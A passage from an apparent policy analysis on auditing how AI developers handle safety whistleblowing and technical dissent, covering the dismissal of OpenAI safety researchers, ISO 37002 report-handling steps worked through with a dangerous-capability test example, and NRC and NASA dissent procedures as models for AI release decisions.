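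OpenAI says its policies were clear, and the researchers say that some were still being written. Both could be true if the general policy on sensitive information was settled but the rules for working with METR were not. To check whether the rule was clear beforehand, the auditor would ask when OpenAI first told staff in writing that Signal wasn't approved, and whether managers knew that Korbak used it and let him continue.

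Note 4 doesn't strictly require a clear rule. If OpenAI enforced a vague rule equally against everyone, the dismissals might be unfair but still unrelated to whistleblowing. But a vague rule gives managers more freedom to choose whom to enforce it against, which makes the comparison with other cases more important.

**How the company treated like cases.** Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier dismissal from OpenAI is a poor comparison. Like the three dismissed safety researchers, he had raised concerns and was accused of a leak, so either could explain why he was fired. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over the alleged leak, and he says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also says he was dismissed on a pretext after taking security concerns to the board,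 as thezvi notes.

A more useful comparison would be with employees who broke the same rules but had never raised a safety concern. The auditor could look for staff who used Signal with recruits, suppliers or friends at other labs, and for anyone who opened mail meant for somebody else. If OpenAI dismissed them too, that supports its account, but if it sent them a reminder, it has to explain the difference. The leak investigation is a good place to start, because the security team interviewed other people and presumably recorded what it found.

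The auditor should also check what happened to staff who criticized the company openly while following its rules. Korbak and colleagues say 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition to slow AI development. If nearly all of them have kept their jobs and normal career prospects, OpenAI probably doesn't dismiss people for public criticism alone. It could still have singled out those who worked most closely with outside safety groups.

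Note 4 works only if an auditor can separate a person's misconduct from their report, and close work with outsiders can make this impossible. If Korbak's contact with METR was part of how he raised his concerns, then a dismissal for that contact is related to his raising them, even if he broke a sensible rule. The same might apply to Balesni and Greenblatt. Wang's use of the executive's mailbox is easier to separate from anything she said about safety, and so is any further breach that OpenAI hasn't described. An auditor should therefore reach a separate finding for each person and each alleged act.

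The auditor can reach one of three findings: the action was related to whistleblowing, it was unrelated, or the evidence doesn't show which. OpenAI holds nearly all the records, so if it refused to share them, the auditor should choose the third finding and explain why. Privacy would be a good reason not to publish personnel files, but an auditor bound by confidentiality could still read them.

Even a finding that the dismissals were unrelated would leave open the question of care under note 3. Balesni wrote that part of him wishes it was only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", The Hans India reports. That would be very different from deliberate retaliation, but carelessness could still count as detrimental conduct if the investigation arose from his work as a whistleblower, or from a belief that he was one.

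The people still at OpenAI may need care as well, since they could become whistleblowers. Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues there are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute and is passing on what others told him, so the auditor should ask current staff directly. thezvi observed that they hadn't commented in public, but they could be silent out of fear, discretion or loyalty to the company. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its rules on contact with outside safety groups, without disclosing anything about the three researchers.

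## Checking the four steps from receipt to closure

Vandekerckhove told EQS that ISO 37002 is really about how organizations handle reports, and that wrongdoing escalates when they handle them badly. Clause 8 contains the guidance on handling reports, and an auditor can check whether a company follows it by tracing a single concern from receipt to closure.

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards if a model can complete any of twelve dangerous tasks at least one time in ten. The testers give the model five attempts at each task. It fails all sixty, and they conclude that it is below the threshold. On a Monday, nine days before the planned release, an engineer reports that five attempts per task are too few to support that conclusion.

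He has a point, because the threshold applies to any single task. A model that could do one of the tasks a tenth of the time would still fail all five attempts at it 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). With thirty attempts at each task, the chance of missing such an ability would fall to 4%. The testers might cite the sixty failures in a row, which are strong evidence that the model can't do every task a tenth of the time (the chance of sixty failures would then be about 0.2%), but not that it can't do one of them that often. Both sides agree on what the testers did and what the model scored, and nobody has misbehaved.

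Only the headings of clauses 8.2, 8.3.1, 8.4.1 and 8.5 are public, so this section relies on Speeki, WeMoral and a third vendor, Safecall, for their content. ISO also has a companion guideline on internal investigations, ISO/TS 37008. *Internal Investigations of Organizations* (2025), from the Bureau of Indian Standards, contains its full text. The criteria below adapt this guidance to a technical concern.

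| Step | Criterion | Evidence to request | Interview question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving (8.2) | The record keeps the engineer's own argument and names the decision it affects | Original message, receipt, first personal reply, register entry | To the engineer: "What did they ask you after you reported this?" | The register says "concern about test quality" and gives no decision date |
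| Assessing (8.3.1) | Somebody able to judge the test grades the concern by what follows if it is right, in time to check it before the decision | Grading form, notes, the release calendar as it stood that day | To the assessor: "What would have made this a higher priority?" | Low priority because the report accuses nobody |
| Addressing (8.4.1) | The company answers the technical question before the decision, postpones the decision, or has the decision-maker record that the question is open | Plan for any repeated test, run logs, requests for a delay | To the reviewer: "Which result would have changed your mind?" | A report that clears the testers and doesn't discuss the number of attempts |
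| Concluding (8.5) | The closing record answers the engineer's question, gives reasons and assigns any follow-up | Closing record, message to the engineer, later test plans | To the engineer: "What answer did you get, and when?" | The reason for closure is "model released" |

### Receiving the concern

Safecall's *ISO 37002 Whistleblowing Standards* and Speeki both report that at least one channel should lead outside the normal management hierarchy. The engineer needs such a channel if his manager approved the test report. With the company's agreement, an auditor can send a harmless trial message through each channel on a Friday evening and note who opens it and when.

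According to WeMoral, which quotes clause 8.1, the standard suggests an immediate automated acknowledgement and a personal message within three working days. Speeki puts acknowledgement under the receiving step, while Safecall puts it under assessing. In either step, an acknowledgement proves little, because a handler could thank the engineer without having opened his attachment.

A reply with questions in it is better evidence that somebody read the report. The handler needs to know which claim the engineer disputes, which decision rests on it, when that decision is due and what would settle the matter. *Guidance for people receiving concerns*, published by Scotland's Independent National Whistleblowing Officer (INWO) for the health service, similarly says that they should be clear from the start about what the person wants to achieve, and explain why if the organization can't achieve it.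 The engineer might want 25 more attempts at every task, which takes days, or only want the executives to know that the claim is weak, which takes one email.

Details can get lost when someone else writes the report. Safecall runs a hotline whose staff ask clarifying questions, document the concern and pass it to the client company, which has to assess it. An operator who usually hears about bullying might reduce the engineer's argument to "insufficient testing", and the next reader would not learn about the five attempts, the twelve tasks or the release date. Safecall doesn't record calls, which protects callers but means an auditor has nothing to check the written version against. The company can solve this by letting the engineer read and correct the record, and the auditor can ask to see his corrections.

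### Grading a concern with no culprit

When handlers assess likelihood and severity during triage, ISO 37002 lets them consider the impact on the public, including people a released model might one day harm. The standard's definition is broad enough to cover the engineer's concern, but the forms companies write for fraud and harassment often won't be.

A form might give one point each for a named suspect, an identifiable victim, harm that has already happened, documents showing a breach, and a financial loss. A report that a manager charged €3,000 of private dinners to the company would score at least four. The engineer's report would score zero, because he accuses nobody, nobody has been hurt yet, and no rule required more than five attempts. A handler who filled in the form correctly would give the dinners high priority and put the dangerous-capability test in a queue with a 30-day target.

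Handlers can also misjudge likelihood by estimating the chance that somebody did something wrong, which is low here because the testers were honest and followed their plan. The relevant likelihood is that the model is above the threshold despite its result. Suppose staff had thought before the test that there was a 20% chance that the model could do exactly one of the tasks a tenth of the time, and that otherwise it could do none of them. Five failures at each task would lower that chance only to 13%, while thirty would lower it to 1%. The 20% is a guess and staff will argue about it, but the calculation shows that the test provided little evidence.

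Severity then depends on what the model could help someone do without the extra safeguards, and on whether the company could undo the release. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded.

The note to ISO's definition doesn't mention time, although Speeki and Safecall both include urgency when they describe the assessment. In a harassment case, urgency usually comes from the risk that the victim will meet the harasser again, and in a fraud case from the risk that somebody will destroy evidence. The engineer's concern is urgent because of a date in the release calendar. If the form has no field for that date, the handler may never look it up.

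An auditor can test the grading by asking each handler to grade both invented reports, the dinners and the five attempts, without consulting the others. The auditor can also check past grades. If the company received fifteen technical concerns last year and graded them all "low", it is more likely that the form is flawed than that all fifteen were trivial.

Triage also includes what ISO calls "preliminary measures". On the first day, before anyone knows whether the engineer is right, the handler can ask the testers to reserve computing time and warn the release manager that the date may slip. These steps take little effort, and the company can cancel them if the concern turns out to be weak.

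### Tying the time limit to the decision

With the Monday of the report as day 0, the company sends a personal acknowledgement on day 2, within the three working days that WeMoral quotes. It releases the model on day 9. On day 30, three weeks after the release, it sends the engineer an update saying that reviewers have begun to look at the test. The company would still meet a policy that promises an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, as OpenAI's does for misconduct.

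Legal limits are no tighter. According to WeMoral, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive allows seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give substantive feedback. WeMoral also cites industry benchmarks in which the median case takes 19 days to close in North America and 69 in Europe. Even at the North American median, a company would answer the engineer ten days after the release.

According to Speeki, the standard recommends completing each step "without undue delay" and within a "reasonable time frame". An auditor could argue that 30 days is an undue delay here, but the company could reply that it is reasonable for most cases. The indicators Speeki lists from clause 9.1.2 don't resolve the disagreement. They include the time taken to acknowledge, assess and close a case, all measured from the day the report arrived. The company could improve every one and still answer most technical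 concerns too late.

A better way to set the time limit is to count back from the decision. Suppose the executives decide on the morning of day 9. They need a day to read the answer, so they should have it by the end of day 7. Somebody needs day 7 to analyse the results and write them up. Raising the number of attempts from five to thirty means 300 more runs. If the testers can do thirty runs at a time and each run takes seven hours, the extra runs take 70 hours, or roughly days 4 to 6. The first assessment therefore has to be finished by the end of day 3.

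A limit of five working days, with the release as a backstop, isn't strict enough for this case. It would let the assessor finish on day 7, leaving one full day for work that takes five. A stricter requirement could read:

> Within one working day of receiving a technical safety concern, the developer shall record the next decision the concern affects, the date of that decision, and the time needed to check the concern and report the result. The developer shall finish the first assessment early enough to leave that much time before the decision, and within five working days of receipt. The decision-maker shall have the answer before deciding. If that is impossible, the developer shall postpone the decision, or the decision-maker shall record beforehand that the concern is unanswered and why the decision can't wait.

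A company that acknowledges the concern on day 2, releases the model on day 9 without any such record, and updates the engineer on day 30 fails this criterion, even if later tests prove the engineer wrong. The auditor can reach that finding without judging the test. Proving that the decision-maker actually had the answer, or knew there wasn't one, is a separate matter.

The criterion gives staff no veto over a release, even if they file a report the day before. A competent assessor can dismiss a weak concern in an hour, with reasons, and the decision-maker can go ahead despite a strong one by signing a statement that it is unanswered. Executives who dislike signing such statements have a reason to get concerns answered earlier.

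A company could also evade the limit by underestimating how long a check takes, or by moving the release earlier after setting the deadline. The logs of the original test show how long the runs take. The calendar's edit history shows whether the date changed and whether anyone then recalculated the deadline.

Some reports will arrive too late for any check. In the benchmarks that WeMoral cites, employees in North America wait an average of eight days before reporting, and those in Europe wait 13. Suppose the testers circulated their report on the day the engineer complained. If he had instead waited eight days, the company would have had only one day before the decision. The developer can reduce this problem by circulating test reports earlier and telling staff when the decision is due.

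If the model is already on the market, the next decision is whether to keep offering it on the same terms. The company may not have a meeting scheduled for that decision, so it has to set a date itself.

### Investigation or a repeated test

An investigation in ISO's sense looks for wrongdoing, so the investigator would check how many attempts the testers made, whether the logs are complete and whether anyone removed a successful run. Those facts matter and might take only an afternoon to establish, but they don't show whether five attempts are enough.

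The companion guideline seems designed for cases in which someone is accused of misconduct. Its examples of wrongdoing are bribery, fraud, harassment, violence and discrimination, and its list of elements for setting the scope includes who allegedly committed the breach. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the plan should consider whether to suspend an employee's contract and revoke access to IT systems, and an annex says it is necessary to retrieve the subject's laptop when an investigation begins. If a handler treated the test's lead designer as the subject, the company could lock out the person best able to rerun the test that week.

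The annex also recommends sending the whistleblower a confidentiality notice and conducting every investigation as if it will end in court. Both are sensible precautions against fraud. But the notice might prevent the engineer from asking a colleague to check his arithmetic, and preparing for a court case takes time he doesn't have.

A technical concern usually needs a technical answer, which the assessor can sometimes find by rereading the framework. If the threshold applied to the model's average success rate over all twelve tasks, the sixty failures would support the testers' claim and the engineer would be wrong. The assessor should check how the threshold is defined before anyone pays for 300 more runs.

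If the threshold does apply to single tasks, the company should repeat the test, and the engineer and the testers should agree in advance on what the results will mean. With thirty attempts per task, they might decide that no successes at any task would support the claim, three or more at one task would put the model above the threshold, and one or two would leave the question open. They need the middle category because a model exactly at the threshold has about an 18% chance of succeeding at most once in thirty attempts. Without a prior agreement, the testers could dismiss a single success as a fluke, or the engineer could treat it as proof.

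The auditor can compare the date of that agreement with the date of the first new run, and check that the testers used the same model version and tools as the planned release. PECB says that confidentiality is needed at all four steps. The handler can ask for the runs without naming the engineer, since a request for more attempts can look like a routine check.

If the repeated test can't finish in time, the company can postpone the decision, or release the model with the extra safeguards switched on until the results arrive. Executives often find the second option easier to accept because it avoids a missed launch. The companion guideline links interim measures to compliance gaps and violations of law, and separately recommends a process for stopping unlawful actions immediately. But a release based on too few attempts may be lawful, so the company needs its own rule on who can order an interim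 delay for a technical reason. An auditor should ask who could have delayed the release by three days, and whether anyone asked that person to.

If the technical check turned up logs showing that a tester had deleted two successful runs, the case would also need a misconduct investigation. The guideline recommends documenting such a change of scope. The repeated test should continue in the meantime, since finding out who deleted the runs would not show how often the model succeeds.

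### How cases close

Speeki says that concluding a case includes formal closure with documented findings, actions on any recommendations and a record of lessons learned. WeMoral adds that the company should report back to the whistleblower and collect feedback, a step it says most weak programmes skip. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the investigation guideline, an allegation can be found substantiated, unsubstantiated or inconclusive. A company's case software may offer different labels, and any of them can be applied to a case even if nobody answered the concern.

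| Closed as | What it should mean in the engineer's case | When it hides an unanswered concern |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld | Five attempts were too few, and the company repeated the test or withdrew the claim | The company improves future tests but releases this model on the old result |
| Not upheld | A competent reviewer explained why the claim holds | The reviewer only found that nobody misbehaved, or the result was inconclusive |
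| Referred | Another team accepted the concern and answered it | The handler closed the case on forwarding it |
| Withdrawn | The engineer saw the reasons and changed his mind | He gave up, or his manager asked him to drop it |
| Overtaken by events | The company cancelled the release or replaced the model | The release went ahead before anyone answered |

Closing a concern as "overtaken by events" is right only if the company has withdrawn the model or its claim that the model is below the threshold. Auditors can expect to see this label when the handler has 30 days to respond but the model is due out in nine. The handler opens the file on day 30, sees that the model has been released and concludes that there is nothing left to decide. The question is still open, and harder to answer after the release, because people are using the model, the company still makes the claim, and the testers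 may be about to give the next model five attempts per task.

A finding of "not upheld" is harder to check because it often covers inconclusive results. WeMoral describes investigations under clause 8.4 as working from a presumption of innocence, so someone accused of fraud should be cleared if nobody can prove the allegation. That presumption protects the testers but doesn't apply to their model. The company claims that the model is below a threshold, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the closing record should state that the company hasn't supported that claim.

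A withdrawal matters less here than in a harassment case, which may fail without the complainant's evidence. The engineer's argument rests on a number in the test report that anyone can check without him. So the company should answer the question even if he withdraws, unless he has found a mistake in his reasoning. The auditor should ask him privately why he withdrew, since the file may contain only a polite email.

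When one team refers a concern to another, the first team should keep the case open until the second has sent an answer. An acceptance date shows that someone took on the concern, but the concern may still go unanswered until after the release.

An auditor can find concerns that were closed without an answer by reading the closed files and sorting them again. Suppose a developer closed all 40 technical concerns it received last year: 6 as upheld, 14 as not upheld, 9 as referred, 3 as withdrawn and 8 as overtaken by events. The auditor finds no technical reason in 5 of the files marked "not upheld" and no answer from the receiving team in 4 of the referrals. One engineer withdrew his concern because he was tired of asking, and in 6 of the cases marked "overtaken by events", the release went ahead without an answer. The company can truthfully report that it closed every case, but it left 16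 of the 40 concerns unanswered. For the other 24, the auditor should compare the date of the answer with the date of the decision.

The engineer should get enough detail to check the reasoning himself. He can check a reply such as "We ran thirty attempts at each task and the model failed them all" or "We ran no further tests because the threshold applies to the average, as the framework states", but not "We reviewed your concern thoroughly and took appropriate action". Companies often keep outcomes vague to protect the privacy of someone they have disciplined, but reporting the number of attempts doesn't affect anyone's privacy. Some test results may be too dangerous to circulate widely, though an engineer who worked with the original results can usually see the new ones.

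When the company asks the person who raised the concern for feedback, it should ask whether it answered their question rather than whether they are satisfied, because they may be annoyed by a good answer or grateful for a kind reply that avoids the issue. If they still disagree, the closing record should include their reasons next to the reviewer's.

If the company upholds the concern, it can draw a lesson as specific as the complaint. Testers need at least 29 attempts at each task to have at most a 5% chance of missing an ability that shows up one time in ten. The company should put that number in its test plan and identify any earlier models it released after only five attempts per task. An auditor who returns a year later can read the latest test report and count the attempts.

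## Procedures built for technical dissent in nuclear regulation and spaceflight

The engineer who thinks five attempts per task are too few isn't accusing anyone, so a form for reporting fraud suits him badly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors, has a form for disagreements like his. If he worked there and were listed to sign off on a draft report, he could refuse and have his reasons attached before the report was issued. NASA has a rule for taking technical disputes up the hierarchy, and after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 it supported the rule with a separate chain of technical authority.

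NRC staff can dissent through the non-concurrence process while a document is still a draft, and through the Differing Professional Opinion programme once the agency has adopted a position. The agency began rolling out a faster version of both procedures on 6 March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The 2020 and 2023 directives are still the best public account of the steps, but the revision replaced their time targets and may have changed other details.

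### Objecting to a draft

Before an NRC manager signs and issues a document, the people listed on it sign to show they agree, which the agency calls concurrence. Under the NRC (2020) directive on non-concurrence, anyone who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft, or who is listed on it, can formally object. Objectors should normally try an informal discussion first. They then fill in a form with their reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission and their proposed alternatives.

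A programme manager checks that the employee is eligible and may try to settle the matter in a meeting with the decision-maker. If that fails, the employee's supervisor has to read the objection and sign the form to confirm having read it. A senior executive, normally the one above the manager who will sign the document, oversees the review and appoints a neutral coordinator. The coordinator summarizes the issues, and the employee corrects the summary. An employee who asked for a written evaluation gets one detailed enough for an independent reader to follow.

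The draft, the objection and the response then go back to everyone on the list, and anyone who had already agreed can withdraw. The manager can sign the document only after the senior executive has signed the form, except in rare cases that the manager must coordinate with the director of the Office of Enforcement. The document's due date sets the schedule, but managers should postpone that date if the review needs more time, and they may not hold the objector responsible for the delay. If the document goes to the agency's top executive or to the commissioners, the form must go with it.

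An auditor who read only the final document would still miss some objections. An employee who disagrees may simply ask to come off the list, and the official copy then doesn't include their name. The supervisor is then responsible for telling the others why. If the objector withdraws partway through, staff remove any sign of the objection from the sign-off page, although the agency keeps the form.

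### Objecting to an established position

The NRC (2023) directive on differing professional opinions covers positions that the agency has already adopted in a signed and dated record. Contractors can use this programme but not the non-concurrence process. The submitter describes the position, their own view, its importance for safety and what might happen if the agency rejects it. They also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and can name possible reviewers in order of preference. Allegations of misconduct go to the Inspector General instead.

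If informal talks fail, the agency sets up a panel for the case, normally with three members, and the rules for choosing them are quite specific:

- One member comes from the submitter's list, if they provided one.
- The chair is a senior executive or senior adviser, normally from a different office than the one handling the case, and never the submitter's supervisor or that supervisor's boss.
- No member should have authority over the submitter.
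- As far as possible, nobody on the panel helped to form the disputed position.
- Every member should know enough to evaluate the issue and have time to do so.

Only the agency's top executive can approve a departure from these rules. The panel and the submitter agree on a summary of the issues, and the panel may consult outside experts. It should not consider the submitter's qualifications or motives.

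The panel's conclusions aren't binding. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision and has to explain it in writing. That person may have approved the original position. An employee who disagrees with the decision can appeal within 15 business days, but a contractor can't. The appeal goes to the agency's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. It has to focus on technical flaws in the decision and doesn't require a new panel.

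The NRC posts closed cases on an internal website and keeps the files for 30 years. The submitter can ask for public release, but management decides. Anyone can also request a file under the Freedom of Information Act.

The 2023 time targets allowed 135 business days: 10 for screening, 10 for an informal settlement, 10 to appoint the panel, 75 for its report and 30 for the decision. An appeal could take another 77 from filing. The directive doesn't suspend the disputed position in the meantime, although senior officials are supposed to act on anything that looks like an immediate danger to the public.

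### Dissent and technical authority at NASA

Under NPR 7120.5, NASA's requirements for managing space flight programmes, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. A dissenter must have a sound rationale and ask management to record and resolve the dispute.

If there is time, the two sides write up the disagreement together. They set out the facts they agree on, each position with its reasons and consequences, and what each side recommends. Representatives of both views approve the document, which goes to the next level of management, with notice to the level above. In urgent cases, they can present the same material orally and write it up afterwards. The dissenter receives the decision and can appeal one level at a time, up to NASA's Administrator.

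Escalating a dispute would achieve little if every manager on the way up were responsible for the same launch date. NASA therefore separates authority over a project's budget and schedule from technical authority, which covers engineering, safety and crew health. People with technical authority get their funding from outside the project and have their own reporting line to the top of the agency, so an engineer can take a dispute to somebody whose budget doesn't depend on launching on time.

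Both chains end with the Administrator, who can overrule the technical side. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some foam-covered parts of its fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, knew of their objection and decided to launch, arguing partly that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery's safe landing doesn't show he was right, because most launches with a serious flaw would also succeed.

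### How well the procedures work

Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that staff use the agency's procedures about ten times a year or less, although it makes thousands of decisions. That may ease the worry that a channel for technical objections would overwhelm an AI developer's handlers with everyday arguments. But people may also rarely use a channel because they are afraid or have given up. In an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) concluded that the number of cases can rise or fall for good or bad reasons and so doesn't measure whether the procedures work.

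A survey suggests that some NRC staff are reluctant to use the two procedures. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015), a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that about 69% were willing to use them. The other 31% may include people who were merely unsure. An earlier review, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process*, recommended that management define its expectations for the process and explain them clearly to staff. The NRC also commissioned a study of reprisal and chilling effects in 2018, and both directives cite that study as one of the reasons for their revision.

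Harrison collected over 400 concerns from interviews, surveys and earlier assessments. They covered delays, trust, the quality of reviews, and the independence and objectivity of reviewers. He then checked them against the NRC's tracking data, which confirmed that cases took too long but could neither confirm nor refute the other concerns, even though the agency had run a formal procedure for years.

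Harrison also compared the NRC with NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), using a 2013 consultant's report. None of the three had any performance measure for dissent except survey questions. Many of his NRC interviewees agreed that the agency would keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to express a differing view and get a response. That is a reasonable aim for an employer, but it would not be enough for someone relying on the procedure to stop an unsafe release.

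The complaint about delays has had the most effect. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to make a differing opinion's impact on schedules "commensurate with the safety significance" of that opinion. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, held a workshop with former commissioners, senior leaders and staff and made a similar recommendation. King told Nuclear News that non-concurrences had historically taken 59 business days. The NRC now aims for 11 to 15, and for 11 to 21 in the Differing Professional Opinion programme.

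The agency plans to save time by ranking each issue with a new safety screening tool, refusing to review the same issue twice, and freeing reviewers from other work. Two pilot cases took 7.5 business days on average. King says the reviews will be just as thorough, but he is describing his own reform, and two cases are too few to show whether he is right.

### A non-concurrence that reached the commissioners

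On 6 February 2026 King asked the commissioners to approve changes to how the agency inspects reactors, including a change to the threshold at which inspectors formally document a minor problem. A staff member had filed a non-concurrence about that change. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) mentioned the objection in its summary and attached it, with the decision-maker's response, as a non-public enclosure. The directive required King to attach the non-concurrence, but mentioning it in the summary was optional.

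The commissioners approved the staff's proposal on 25 March (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC expects fewer findings of very low safety significance as a result, though plant operators must still correct the underlying problems.

The public doesn't know what the objector argued or whether the draft changed in response, so outsiders can't judge who was right. But they can tell that the objection was among the papers when the commissioners decided 47 days later. An outsider could learn less about an objection to an AI model's release from a typical whistleblowing system's case statistics.

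### Comparison with ISO 37002

| | ISO 37002 | NRC non-concurrence | NRC Differing Professional Opinion | NASA formal dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Suspected or actual wrongdoing | Disagreement with a draft during sign-off | Disagreement with an established position | Disagreement with a decision or action |
| Must anyone allege wrongdoing? | Yes, though ISO's definition is broad | No | No | No |
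| Who must read the dissent | The people who handle reports | The supervisor, the executive overseeing the review, and everyone on the sign-off list | The panel and the senior manager who decides | The next level of management |
| Does it go with the decision papers? | No public heading provides for this | Yes | Yes, if a related paper goes to the top executive or the commissioners | Yes, as a joint document for the manager who decides |
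| Appeal | No public heading provides for this | None, but the employee can then use the other NRC programme | One, for employees only | Level by level, up to the Administrator |
| Anonymity | The organization decides | No | No, but a manager can submit on behalf of an employee who wants confidentiality | Not if both sides write the document together |

ISO 37002 handles anonymity better than these procedures do. Harrison lists an anonymous option at NASA, presumably through a separate channel, since nobody can co-write a document anonymously. He also wrote that the NRC accepts anonymous submissions to its Differing Professional Opinion programme, but the 2023 directive excludes them and sends them elsewhere. A developer therefore still needs a whistleblowing channel for people who are afraid to sign an objection.

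### What an AI developer could copy

The most useful rule is that nobody can sign a decision until any objection to it has been answered and the decision documents include both the objection and the answer. A developer that approves releases in a meeting or a chat thread would first have to introduce a written release document and list the people who must agree to it, including those who ran the dangerous-capability tests. The developer should also let outside testers object, even though the NRC's non-concurrence process doesn't let contractors do so.

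Sending the papers round again would take little effort and could change the outcome. Suppose the head of safeguards agreed to the release on Monday because the test report put the model below the threshold, and on Thursday she reads the engineer's calculation and the testers' response. She could then withdraw her agreement, and the executives would see that two people object.

NASA's joint document suits this dispute well. The engineer and the testers could write it on Tuesday, the day after his report. They agree that the model failed all sixty attempts and that the threshold is one success in ten on any single task. They disagree about whether five attempts per task are enough to support the company's claim. He recommends thirty per task, and they recommend releasing on schedule. An executive could read the page in five minutes, and neither side could misrepresent the other because both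 must agree to the text.

Writing up a disagreement jointly could also pressure a junior engineer to soften his argument. The NRC avoids this by letting the objector write alone and then agree on a summary with a neutral coordinator. An AI developer could let the objector choose whether to write jointly or alone.

The rules for choosing a panel would help in finding reviewers who are both independent and competent. A researcher who picks one of the three members has less reason to assume that the company has fixed the result. In a small field, she may have to choose someone from outside the company, with access agreed beforehand.

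The NRC's procedure is a weaker example when the agency's top executive is the signer. An executive above the signer normally oversees a non-concurrence, but in that case one of the signer's subordinates usually does. An AI developer whose chief executive approves releases has the same problem. It could ask a member of the board's safety committee to oversee these cases, provided the member can respond within a day or two.

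Of the two AI developers with a public reporting policy, OpenAI comes closer to having a procedure for technical dissent. But its policy doesn't give staff the right to attach an objection to the release papers, so whether the executives see an objection depends on the Compliance team.

### What would need changing

**Speed.** The engineer reported his concern seven business days before the release. Even the NRC's two pilot cases took slightly longer than that on average, and its old target of 135 business days is longer than many models remain their company's newest. A developer needs a review deadline set by counting back from the release date. The Differing Professional Opinion programme is a better template for objections to products already on sale, if the developer uses something like the NRC's new targets and lets a named executive restrict the product during the review.

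Copying the safety screening tool would be riskier. NRC staff can often assess an issue using decades of operating experience and established methods for estimating risk. In the engineer's case, the significance of the concern depends on whether the model is above the threshold, which is the point in dispute. A screener who trusts the test report would rank his concern low and give it a brief review, unless required to assume that he is right.

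The NRC doesn't profit from approving a reactor, but an AI developer's executives may gain a great deal from a release. NASA is closer to their position because it builds and launches its own missions under schedule pressure. A developer that copied only the dissent form would leave out the part of NASA's system it most needs, which is the independence of the people who review safety objections. The head of the product shouldn't be able to influence those reviewers' budget, performance ratings or promotions. The chief executive would still control both the product team and the reviewers, as NASA's Administrator does, which is another reason to involve the board.

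NRC staff who dissent have legal backing. They can report reprisals to the Inspector General or the Office of Special Counsel, and they can take safety concerns to Congress. A company can rewrite its own procedure soon after an awkward objection. A large developer could make that harder by including the procedure in its published safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, and Illinois's SB 315 will do the same from January 2027. Public bodies can also be pressured, and the NRC shortened its reviews after both Congress and the president had demanded faster licensing.

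A developer will rarely want to publish an objection that describes a model's weaknesses or how to get past its safeguards. It can still give the objection to the people who decide, as the NRC did in the inspection case when it withheld the objection from the public but gave it to the commissioners. Staff could see closed cases with dangerous details removed. According to Harrison, the FDA's survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible. If the developer records the effect of each objection from the start, it could also tell outsiders how many it received and how many changed a release.

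## Tracing a concern to the person who decides

Under the NRC's rules, when staff send the commissioners a paper that a staff member has disputed, the objection goes with it, so an auditor can find both in one set of documents. At an AI developer without such a rule, the auditor has to piece together the concern's route from case files, messages and release papers. They first need to decide what counts as reaching the decision-maker, because a concern can arrive too late, or so altered that the person who raised it wouldn't recognize it.

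### Five tests

Take the engineer who thinks that five attempts per task can't show that a model is below a danger threshold. His concern reached the decision-maker if it passes all of these tests:

| Test | Passes if | Records to request | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person | Somebody who could stop, delay or change the release received the concern | Release approval, written delegations of authority, distribution lists | It stopped with the head of the evaluation team |
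| In time | That person had it at least one working day before deciding | Access log of the release papers, calendar, deployment log | It was in a folder they opened after the launch |
| Intact | Their version gave the disputed claim, the reason and the consequence for the release | The original message and every later summary, with edit histories | "Some comments on sample size" |
| Answered | Before deciding, they gave or adopted reasons that deal with the argument, or recorded why the decision couldn't wait for an answer | Minutes, approval note, reviewer's reply | "Noted" |
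| Returned | The engineer received that answer | The message to him, and his own account | "Your case is now closed" |

The auditor should establish who had authority over the decision before checking who received the concern. Otherwise, the auditor may be tempted to accept whichever senior name appears in the file. If a committee approves releases, every voting member needs to receive the concern, because the chair could otherwise filter what the others see. Sending it to a vice president who attends the meeting but has no vote doesn't show that it reached a decision-maker.

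Companies sometimes decide before the meeting that records the decision, which can make it hard to judge whether a concern arrived in time. Suppose that on day 6 the chief executive promises a large customer the model for the afternoon of day 9, and the executives meet that morning. Going by the minutes, a concern that reached them on day 7 was in time, but in practice it was too late. The auditor can look for such promises in launch plans and customer emails, and treat the date of the promise as the decision date if nobody could realistically have gone back on it.

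A concern usually gets shorter on its way up, and its point can be lost even if each summary is fair to the one before. For example, an engineer writes that five attempts have a 59% chance of missing an ability the model shows one time in ten, so the company can't claim that the model is below the threshold. The handler writes that he "questions whether the number of attempts was sufficient". The evaluation team's slide has "feedback on sample size, team comfortable with result", and the release summary has "evaluations complete, minor comments addressed". The executive who signs the release doesn't learn that the engineer thinks the tests can't support the company's claim.

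To check whether a concern reached the decision-maker intact, the auditor can show the final version to an evaluation specialist who doesn't know the case and ask what the objection is. The concern fails this check if the specialist can't say which claim is in dispute and why. A version short enough to fit on a slide can still pass, such as "Five tries per task would miss this ability more often than not, so we can't say the model is below the threshold."

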